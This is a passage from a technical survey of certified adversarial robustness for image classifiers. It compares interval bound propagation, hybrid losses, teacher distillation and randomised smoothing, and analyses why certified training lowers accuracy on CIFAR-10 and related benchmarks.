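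Some of the improvement came from shifting training gradually from the clean loss to the bound, as the original IBP method did. Later work had dropped this gradual shift as unnecessary, but in the search, it proved very important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and IBP did better when training spent more time on the clean loss. CROWN-IBP also did better at 2/255 when it kept some of its tighter bound to the end of training, but at 8/255 it had to finish almost entirely on plain IBP.

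At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the combined Pareto front, and their certified accuracies hardly differed. Retuned IBP reached 35.35%, against 35.84% for AD-CERT, the best ReLU result from 2026. This difference is no larger than the variation Kaulen and colleagues saw when they retrained networks from different random starts. The newer methods' advantage at this budget is mostly a few points of standard accuracy.

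The retuned scores are too high because the search chose its settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255, though training on fewer images may have contributed. The search also trained each candidate only once, which favours lucky runs, and some candidates on the front were no longer on it after retraining.

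CC-Dist's settings were also tuned on the evaluation images. Small differences between recent certified methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, but test-set tuning can't explain a gap of 20 points or more in standard accuracy.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate but hard to certify, so two 2026 methods use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certified one. In this form of knowledge distillation, the student network learns both to imitate the teacher and to predict the correct labels. The teacher has the same seven-layer design as the student, and its weights stay fixed.

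CC-Dist makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values in the last hidden layer. It builds on CC-IBP, a hybrid that mixes the attacked margin with the IBP bound on the margin before computing the loss. CC-Dist mixes the features in the same way. Let h be a student feature at the attack point, l and u its IBP limits, and t the teacher's value for that feature on the clean image. With the same weight α as in CC-IBP, the method forms a small interval and penalises whichever end lies further from t:

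$$\underline{h}_i = (1-\alpha)\,h_i + \alpha\, l_i, \qquad \overline{h}_i = (1-\alpha)\,h_i + \alpha\, u_i$$

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CC}} + \beta \sum_i \max\big\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\big\}$$

The coefficient β is 5 divided by the number of features. In the two-pixel network from earlier, the student's features at the attack point are 0.8 and 0.2, and their IBP intervals run from 0.7 to 1.1 and from 0 to 0.3. With α = 0.5, the mixed intervals run from 0.75 to 0.95 and from 0.1 to 0.25. If the teacher's features are 1.0 and 0, the interval ends furthest from them are 0.75 and 0.25. Each is 0.25 away, so the squared distances add up to 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Training can reduce this sum by moving the attacked features towards the teacher's or by narrowing the IBP intervals.

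AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

P_t(x) is the teacher's set of probabilities for the clean image, and P_s(x_adv) is the student's set for an image that an attack has altered to fool the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Only the IBP loss uses the correct label.

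Imitating the teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to cat and 20% to dog, the divergence is smallest when the student's logit for cat exceeds its logit for dog by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The usual cross-entropy loss with a single correct label has no finite target, because it keeps falling as the gap between the correct label's logit and the others grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, but they have not isolated this as the cause of the improvement.

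The student has to be trained on attacked images to be robust. At 8/255 and without the IBP term, a student trained to match an adversarially trained teacher only on clean images had 81.3% standard accuracy and 0.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A student trained to match the teacher under attack had 77.1% and 41.6%, close to the teacher's 79.0% and 42.5%.

### What distillation gained

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* provides the cleanest evidence, comparing CC-Dist with CC-IBP using the same code. The table gives average accuracies over six runs, first without the teacher and then with it.

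| Benchmark | Standard | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% → 81.6% | 69.0% → 70.6% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% → 55.2% | 36.1% → 36.4% | 34.9% → 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% → 43.9% | 30.0% → 32.3% | 26.5% → 27.6% |

All the gains at the two smaller budgets are larger than the uncertainty between runs, but at 8/255 this is true only of the one-point gain in standard accuracy. Adding a teacher to SABR and MTL-IBP also gave clear gains in standard accuracy and accuracy under attack at small budgets, but no clear gain of any kind at 8/255.

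More of AD-CERT's gain is in certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than that of MTL-IBP in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues across the three settings. Its standard accuracy is 4.1 points higher on Tiny ImageNet, 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The two papers disagree about how good CC-Dist is. Melis and colleagues retrained it in their own code and got 59.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 64.6% for the original CC-Dist network and 65.2% for a new run of AD-CERT. The retrained network was almost as accurate as the original on clean images and under attack, so it seems to have been harder to verify rather than much less robust. It had a different teacher, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the difference. In each method's own published results, AD-CERT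 leads by only 0.3 to 0.5 points of certified accuracy, and CC-Dist has the higher standard accuracy on all three benchmarks.

Better tuning of the older methods produced gains of a similar size without a teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuned SABR has slightly higher standard accuracy and slightly lower certified accuracy than CC-Dist. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has 30.7% certified accuracy, about 2.5 points more than either distilled network. The verifiers differed, though, and CC-Dist's attacked accuracy is 32.3%, so a better verifier could reverse that order. Neither 2026 distillation paper used a search as broad as that of Kaulen and colleagues, so it isn't known whether combining such tuning with a teacher would produce larger gains than either alone.

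### What remains between teacher and student

The next table shows the gap between each student and its own teacher, split in the same way as before. The headline gap is the teacher's attacked accuracy minus the student's certified accuracy, and the last two columns add up to it. All figures are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Student | Gap in standard accuracy | Headline gap | Teacher's lead under attack | Student's attacked minus certified |
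|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 6.7 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| | AD-CERT | 9.5 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 23.0 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| | AD-CERT | 19.9 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 3.4 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| | AD-CERT | 6.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

At the two smaller budgets, roughly half to 70% of the headline gap comes from images on which the attack failed to fool the student and the verifier failed to prove it robust. Extra verification time alone probably won't close this part of the gap. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left their final fronts unchanged. A better verification algorithm might close some of it, as might training that makes the network easier to verify without making it less accurate.

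At 8/255, the student is less robust than its teacher, and its standard accuracy is about 20 points lower. AD-CERT's gap of 19.9 points makes it look slightly better than it is, because its teacher's standard accuracy was only 73.6%, about 5 points below that of CC-Dist's teacher and of EDAC.

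## Why does training on a bound cost accuracy?

Certified and adversarial training both aim for a classifier that labels every permitted version of an image correctly, and this aim lowers standard accuracy however the network is trained. The table shows, in percentage points, how much standard accuracy drops from ordinary training to PGD training for the seven-layer network in CTBENCH, the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, and how much further it drops with a hybrid loss or with pure interval bounds.

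| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Drop with PGD training | Further drop with MTL-IBP | Further drop with IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.6 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 20.0 |

### Why robustness itself costs accuracy

Some useful evidence is easy for an attacker to destroy. Suppose a classifier has to tell class +1 from class −1 using 101 numbers. The first number is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The other 100 are each weakly informative, with an average of 0.3 times the class and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging these 100 numbers reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change every number by 0.6 can shift that average from 0.3 to −0.3, which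 makes its sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.6 can't flip the sign of the first number, so a classifier that uses only that number keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but on clean inputs it is almost 5 points less accurate than one that uses the average.

Robust training can also reduce accuracy when data is scarce. De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite a proof by Raghunathan and colleagues that adversarial training on a small sample can raise standard error, even if the labels are noise-free and no permitted change alters the correct label. With few images, many different boundaries fit the training set, and requiring robustness around each image can favour a boundary that is less accurate on other images. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also cite a proof by Clarysse and colleagues that adversarial training can even raise robust error when the perturbations point straight towards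 the class boundary.

A boundary that stays some distance from every training image may also be more complicated than one that only separates the images, and so need a larger network. This is consistent with the results of Mądry and colleagues, where PGD training failed on very small networks.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to the 12.6 points lost at 8/255. They apply equally to certified training, so they don't explain why it loses another 10 to 30 points on colour images.

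### Training against impossible outputs

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the additional drop in accuracy to unstable neurons. A convex relaxation is much looser at these neurons than at others, so it allows a larger set of outputs than an attacker can reach. If this larger set crosses the class boundary and the reachable set doesn't, training corrects an error that no permitted image causes. De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe this as noise in the training signal, which regularises the network too much and makes it too simple for the task.

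The two-pixel network from earlier shows how such a false error can arise. With its constant set to 0.57, no permitted image fools it, but its COAP bound is negative, so gradient descent on that bound changes the weights as if an attacker could fool it. In a network with thousands of units, trained on thousands of images, such changes compete with those needed to fix real errors.

A short calculation shows how the looseness depends on the limits l and u on a neuron's input. COAP lets the neuron's output range between two parallel lines whose vertical distance is

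$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}$$

For the unstable unit in the example, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the distance is 0.03/0.4 = 0.075. Doubling both limits doubles it to 0.15. A larger budget widens the limits and makes more units unstable, and both effects loosen the bound. Later layers then start from wider limits.

### Alignment and margin

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested this account by varying three properties of the task that should affect the number of unstable neurons: the budget, the shape of the set of permitted changes, and the distance between the classes. The earlier comparison covered the budget's effect on COAP.

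They describe the shape by its alignment. For each input x, let s be the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary of the best possible robust classifier. The alignment of a threat model S is the average, over the data, of the largest cosine between s and any permitted change δ:

$$\mathrm{Alignment}(\mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \frac{s^{\top}\delta}{\|s\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2}\right]$$

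It equals 1 if the attacker can always move the input straight toward the boundary, and is close to 0 if every permitted change is almost parallel to the boundary.

To vary the alignment, they let the attacker move only along any one of k random, mutually perpendicular directions, by at most ε either way. Adding directions raises the alignment but leaves the budget unchanged. On the ten-dimensional spheres used in the budget experiment, the shortest path to the boundary runs along the radius, and the alignment calculated from the definition is about 0.26 for one direction and 0.61 for all ten. This threat model also makes testing simpler, because a search along each line finds the worst permitted change exactly, so a weak attack can't explain the measured gap.

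On the spheres, with a budget of 5 and a margin of 20, the gap between COAP and adversarial training widened as the number of directions grew, reaching 25 points in standard error and 45 in robust error. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2.5 and a small convolutional network, the gap reached 15 points in standard error but only 5 in robust error. Adversarial training used the exact search there too. The trend on MNIST was similar.

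However, alignment as defined here can't explain why the gaps were larger under l2 than under l-infinity. Both kinds of ball contain a short step in every direction, and the cosine doesn't depend on the step's length, so the alignment is always 1 for both.

The margin is the smallest distance between two data points of different classes:

$$\gamma = \min_{i,j:\;y_i\neq y_j} \|x_i - x_j\|_2$$

In the spheres dataset, the margin between classes is the difference between the two radii. With an l2 budget of 4, shrinking this margin widened the gap between COAP and adversarial training to as much as 30 points in standard error and 35 in robust error. De Bartolomeis and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10 because there is no practical way to increase the margin between classes of real photographs, such as cats and dogs.

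The margin and budget experiments probably measure mostly the same thing, the size of the budget relative to the space between the classes. Scaling every distance by the same factor leaves the problem unchanged, so halving the margin is much like doubling the budget, apart from the curvature of the spheres.

### Do unstable neurons cause the gap?

In these experiments, the number of unstable neurons rose with the alignment and the budget, and fell with the margin. De Bartolomeis and colleagues averaged the share of unstable neurons over the data in each epoch and summed it over training. They suggest that a larger budget or a smaller margin requires a boundary made of more linear pieces. Neurons then switch in more places, and with the training points close to the boundary, more neurons are unstable.

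This evidence is correlational. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed. A task that needs a more complicated decision boundary could create more unstable neurons and, separately, be harder to learn from a bound.

The number of unstable neurons in a finished network is also a poor predictor of its accuracy. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues estimated upper and lower limits on this number for CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2/255. They used interval bounds for the upper limit. For the lower limit, they added random noise to each image 50 times and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive.

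| Training | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% to 1.26% | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% to 1.69% | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| SABR | 1.37% to 2.82% | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% to 3.42% | 78.8% | 64.4% |

The networks with more unstable neurons have higher accuracy on clean images and higher certified accuracy. This suggests that removing unstable neurons causes much of the loss in accuracy. Pure IBP penalises the looseness of the bound at every unstable neuron, so training removes them, which also limits the functions the network can compute. A hybrid loss leaves more of them for the verifier to handle. These results don't refute De Bartolomeis and colleagues, whose account is about neurons that are unstable while a bound drives the training.

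### Tighter relaxations and harder losses

In many experiments, training with a tighter relaxation produces a worse network, so looseness is not the whole problem. Jovanović and Balunović call this the paradox of certified training. They tested it by training the same networks with five relaxations and certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it.

The tightness score is measured on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. It is the area under the curve of the share of images each relaxation certifies as the perturbation budget grows, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation. The hBox relaxation tracks how stable neurons depend on earlier layers but uses plain intervals at unstable ones. CROWN-IBP here keeps its linear bound throughout training instead of switching to IBP. The last two columns give certified accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

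| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| COAP | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

The result for hBox shows that the problem lies in the training process. hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. Certifying the IBP-trained MNIST network with hBox would therefore give a certified accuracy of at least 86.8%, so training with hBox failed to find weights that good even though they exist. Jovanović and Balunović state a general theorem that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation never gives a lower certified accuracy.

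Two properties of the loss have been proposed as causes. One is discontinuity, a sudden jump in the bound after a small change in a weight. Suppose a network with a single weight w takes a pixel x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is exactly 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either zero or the ReLU's own input, and chooses between them by comparing the input's limits l and u. When w is zero or slightly below, CROWN chooses zero and correctly computes a smallest output of 1. When w is slightly above zero, it chooses the input and computes a smallest output of w, which is close to 0. Gradient descent can't take this drop into account, because the slope on one side contains no information about the value on the other. The bounds of hBox jump in a similar way when an unstable neuron becomes active.

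The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. IBP only adds, multiplies by weights and applies ReLUs, so its bound is piecewise linear in the first layer's weights when the later layers' weights are fixed. COAP divides by u − l at every unstable neuron, and both limits depend on the weights, so its bound is a ratio of polynomials. Each further layer can multiply their degree. For a network with three linear layers of 100 units each, the formulas of Jovanović and Balunović give a degree of 1 for IBP, up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and up to 60,000 for COAP and CROWN. A loss with a high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But these degrees are worst-case limits, and a high one doesn't prove that a particular loss is hard to minimise.

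The evidence for continuity is better than the evidence for the unstable-neuron account, because Jovanović and Balunović could vary continuity directly. They widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount before each ReLU, and compared this with versions that widened them by less but in jumps. With a widening of 1, the smooth version certified 80.0% of the MNIST images. A tighter version with few jumps certified 81.8%, and one with very many jumps certified only 57.0%, with large differences between runs. The benefit of a tighter bound outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from very many. Because these relaxations are artificial, the experiment shows more clearly that discontinuities can ruin training than how much they hurt CROWN.

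Repairing the relaxations was difficult. When Jovanović and Balunović fixed CROWN's lower line to stop it switching, new jumps appeared where a neuron became inactive. Removing those as well made the bound much looser, and both versions trained worse networks than CROWN did. None of the modifications they tried beat IBP. In a later summary, *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović considers it more promising to change the training procedure around the existing relaxations, as SABR does.

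### When tighter relaxations win

Jovanović and Balunović tested only large l-infinity budgets. In the comparison by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, COAP did better than the looser relaxations at 2/255 and under l2, so the paradox that tighter relaxations give worse training results does not hold in general.

Continuity and sensitivity could also explain the results at the small budget. COAP's complicated factor u/(u − l) appears only at unstable neurons, and a small budget makes few neurons unstable. COAP's loss is then close to the simple loss of a network with only stable neurons, while IBP's bound is still loose because it ignores which pixels its neurons share. This explanation is plausible but not established, because nobody has measured the sensitivity of COAP's loss at 2/255. Under l2, IBP also stops accounting for the attacker's total budget after the first layer, which makes its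 bound so loose that even a well-behaved loss helps little.

At large perturbation budgets, COAP's loss of accuracy seems to come from training on its bound. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, De Bartolomeis and colleagues' COAP network misclassified 73.7% of clean images, while their IBP network misclassified 3.3%. Both networks had the same images, budget and architecture, so none of these can explain why COAP did so much worse.

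### What interval bounds do to the weights

IBP's loss may be easy to minimise, but minimising it changes the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how, starting with networks that have no ReLUs. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true range of each output has a radius of

$$|W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{whereas IBP computes} \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon$$

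with the budget ε applied to every input. The bars remove minus signs. In the true range, effects with opposite signs cancel before the signs are removed, but IBP removes them first, so nothing cancels. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the IBP radius. (Unlike the score of Jovanović and Balunović, it describes a network and not a relaxation.) A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is extremely loose.

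Near the clean image, both hidden units of the two-pixel network are on. Pixel x₁ raises the margin by 1 through the first unit and lowers it by 1 through the second, so its true effect is zero. IBP adds the sizes of the two effects and gives x₁ a weight of 2. Pixel x₂ raises the margin through both units, and IBP correctly gives it a weight of 2. The true radius is therefore 2ε and IBP's is 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5.

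For IBP to be exact, all paths from a given input to a given output must have effects of the same sign. This severely limits what the network can compute. Suppose that all its weights are nonzero, and that brightening pixel A raises the scores for both cat and dog. If brightening pixel B raises the score for cat, it can't lower the score for dog. A network with d inputs and d outputs has d² such effects, but only 2d − 1 of their signs can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100.

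Networks start far from this condition. Mao and colleagues proved that in two linear layers with random weights, tightness shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, and is about 0.056 for 500 hidden units. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. They also proved, under some technical assumptions, that the part of the IBP loss due to the budget increases tightness.

Compression also loosens IBP's bounds. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a network can pass them through a narrow layer and lose little. For a random projection to k dimensions and back, in a very high-dimensional space, the theorem of Mao and colleagues implies that IBP's intervals become about 0.64k times as wide. For k = 100, they become about 64 times as wide, while the tightest possible boxes would become about 8 times as wide. A wider network doesn't have to compress as much.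 Doubling the width of the seven-layer network raised both accuracies in most of their tests, but certified accuracy on the training images with IBP training peaked at seven layers and fell as they added more.

Jovanović and Balunović cite a proof that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so the loss of accuracy is not inevitable in principle. But the proof doesn't show that such a network has a practical size or that gradient descent can find it.

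### How much does the restriction cost?

Mao and colleagues measured the tightness of ReLU networks near each image, treating the pattern of on and off units as fixed. The table shows their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT combines an attack with a tighter relaxation and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for both methods come from earlier papers.

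| Training | Budget | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
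| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At 2/255, most of IBP's accuracy loss is unnecessary. IBP-R has 15 points more standard accuracy than IBP and almost 11 points more certified accuracy, with a tightness of only 0.033. CTBENCH's results also support this. On its MTL-IBP network, interval bounds alone certified 0.6% of the images, but a complete verifier certified 64.4%. A network can evidently be certifiable without coming close to the condition that makes IBP exact.

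The same measurements don't support this explanation at 8/255. Standard accuracy drops by almost 18 points from PGD to COLT, while tightness rises only from 0.007 to 0.057. Going from IBP-R to SABR raises tightness to 0.95 but lowers standard accuracy by only 3 more points, and certified accuracy rises by 3 points. Most of the loss in standard accuracy at this budget therefore appears even in networks whose interval bounds are very loose. The comparison mixes results from different papers, but differences in training are unlikely to explain the whole drop from PGD to COLT.

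In a separate experiment by Mao and colleagues with a three-layer network, training with IBP or SABR at larger budgets raised the tightness to as much as 0.98, while PGD training barely affected it. High tightness went with lower certified accuracy at budgets up to about 1.3/255, but with higher certified accuracy from about 2.6/255, because it allowed more of the robust images to be proved robust. In SABR, the tightness depended on the size of the small box used in training, not on the full budget.

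### Switching neurons and unused ones

The experiments in CTBENCH concern a different kind of simplicity, which is having fewer linear pieces in the network within the perturbation budget. Each neuron that switches on or off within the budget creates a border between two pieces. Mao and colleagues call this division fragmentation and estimate it with the random-noise test that gave the lower limits for unstable neurons.

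Adversarial training also greatly reduces fragmentation compared with ordinary training, and certified training reduces it further. On MNIST at 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many switching neurons as the network trained with EDAC, the stronger form of adversarial training. A network with fewer pieces is easier to verify. It is also easier to attack thoroughly, because the gradient at one point is a better guide to the rest of the box. This probably explains why hybrid methods often do well with a one-step attack.

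Measurements only partly support the idea that IBP loses accuracy by permanently turning off neurons, which it may do because an inactive neuron can't make a bound loose. Mao and colleagues counted the neurons that were on for clean MNIST images, which was 43% after ordinary training. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the hybrid methods TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons on than IBP did, yet their networks were more accurate. At 0.3, both hybrids left more neurons on than they had at 0.1, but IBP did not. EDAC behaved like the hybrids.

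On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger perturbation budget than at the smaller one, but no certified method did. Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training still underuses neurons when the budget is large. This underuse fits the 18-point accuracy drop at 8/255 better than tightness does, but no one has tested whether forcing more neurons to stay active restores accuracy.

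The certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, 5,206 were certified for none of the six certified networks in CTBENCH, compared with an expected 766 if the networks had failed independently. All six were certified on 2,268 images, compared with an expected 18. Some images are evidently hard for every method, whatever its relaxation or weighting, and a better-behaved loss may not help much with them.

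### Which explanation fits which gap

At small l-infinity budgets, the restriction on the weights explains most of the accuracy that pure IBP loses. Training with a hybrid loss relaxes the restriction and recovers about half of the additional standard accuracy that IBP loses on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The cause of the remaining gap of 10 or so points is less clear. It may arise because the network must have few enough unstable neurons for a verifier to handle, and better tuning or an adversarially trained teacher closes some of it.

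COAP's growing deficit best fits the explanation that unstable neurons cause it and sensitivity makes it worse. Looser bounds create more false errors, and each unstable neuron also makes the loss more complex. The sphere experiments can't separate these two effects, since both grow with the number of unstable neurons.

IBP's successes at large l-infinity budgets are consistent with the unstable-neuron account. The account predicts that a larger budget makes training on a bound worse, but that prediction assumes the bound stays loose, and IBP training tightens its own bound by changing the network. For the IBP network of De Palma and colleagues at 24/255, intervals alone certified nearly as many images as survived AutoAttack, so almost no false errors remained by the end of training. IBP was minimising something very close to the true worst-case loss, while PGD was minimising the loss at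 points that a short attack found.

The IBP network had much lower standard accuracy than the PGD-10 network and only slightly higher accuracy under attack. So for robust accuracy, the benefit of an accurate training signal only slightly outweighed the harm from restricting the weights.

The largest unexplained loss is the drop in standard accuracy that every certified method shows at 8/255. Interval tightness explains only a few points of this drop, and the difficulty of minimising a tight relaxation's loss can't be the main cause for IBP, whose loss is comparatively simple. The remaining candidates are too little capacity in small networks, too many inactive neurons, and the need to have few unstable neurons. Testing each would require changing it while holding the others fixed, an obstacle De Bartolomeis and colleagues also met with unstable neurons.

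## Do randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks pay the same price?

Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks guarantee robustness without computing bounds for each neuron. Both still lose accuracy, so unstable neurons can't be the only reason that guarantees reduce accuracy. Under small l2 budgets, though, they can lose much less than COAP did. On CIFAR-10, the best recent systems of both kinds have over 90% standard accuracy with the help of extra training data, whereas COAP's small network had about 60% at an l2 budget of 36/255.

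### The vote and its radius

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary network, called the base classifier, into a voter. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value, and define the smoothed classifier g from the base classifier f as

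$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image with an l2 length below R can alter the winner, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

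The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

In the proof, the base classifier that an attacker could fool most easily, among all those that give 90% of the noisy copies the winning label, is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image by a distance r towards that boundary lowers the winner's probability to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). For r = 0.3 this is about 75%, and for r = 0.64 it is exactly 50%. Every other base classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well. The formula is tight, meaning that no larger radius is valid for all base classifiers with those probabilities.

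Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability. The limit holds with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate for a given image has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the network assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to that class, the limit is about 0.897, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.63.

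### What more noise costs

A larger σ increases the radius for any given vote but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 length of about 14, far more than the certified radii. The base classifier has to classify these noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same amount of noise. The table gives their results for ImageNet, a set of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, using the best noise level for each radius.

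| l2 radius | Best noise level σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers standard accuracy by 23 points. The lower noise level can't certify large radii, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

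More noise eventually stops helping, even if only the radius matters. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) raised the noise level σ from 0.12 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10. The average radius for correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. When misclassified images counted as zero, the average peaked at 0.51 for σ = 0.5 and fell to 0.32 for σ = 3.0. Dividing the second average by the first suggests that standard accuracy dropped from about 82% to 18%, and the drop was much larger for some classes than for others.

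*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid the choice between small and large radii by selecting a noise level for each image. It reports strong results across a range of radii, which a single noise level can't achieve, using only modestly more computation than standard smoothing.

### Better base classifiers

Training on random noise prepares the base classifier for typical noisy images, but the radius also depends on how securely the correct label wins the vote. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore combined smoothing with adversarial training. For each training image, their attack looks for a nearby image x′ on which the smoothed classifier does badly, and the base classifier then trains on noisy copies of x′. With F_y for the probability that the base network gives the correct label, the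 attack maximises

$$-\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big]$$

The loss has to average the probabilities over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. The average probability is 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two losses instead would give 1.20, because a confident mistake on one copy has a very large loss, although it counts as only one vote. Earlier attacks that averaged the losses were ineffective against smoothed classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier also gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it doesn't prepare the network for noise.

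At a radius of 0.5, this training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. It hardly affected standard accuracy, according to figures from earlier papers collected in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). On CIFAR-10, for example, the two smoothed classifiers had standard accuracies of 75.0% and 75.6%.

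Another way to handle the noise is to remove it before classification. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which needed no retraining. Carlini and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which is already trained to remove Gaussian noise because it generates images by turning such noise into a picture step by step. Their method finds the diffusion step that corresponds to σ and predicts the clean image from there in a single step. This gave higher accuracy than running all the remaining steps, possibly because each further step adds fresh noise and loses some information about the original.

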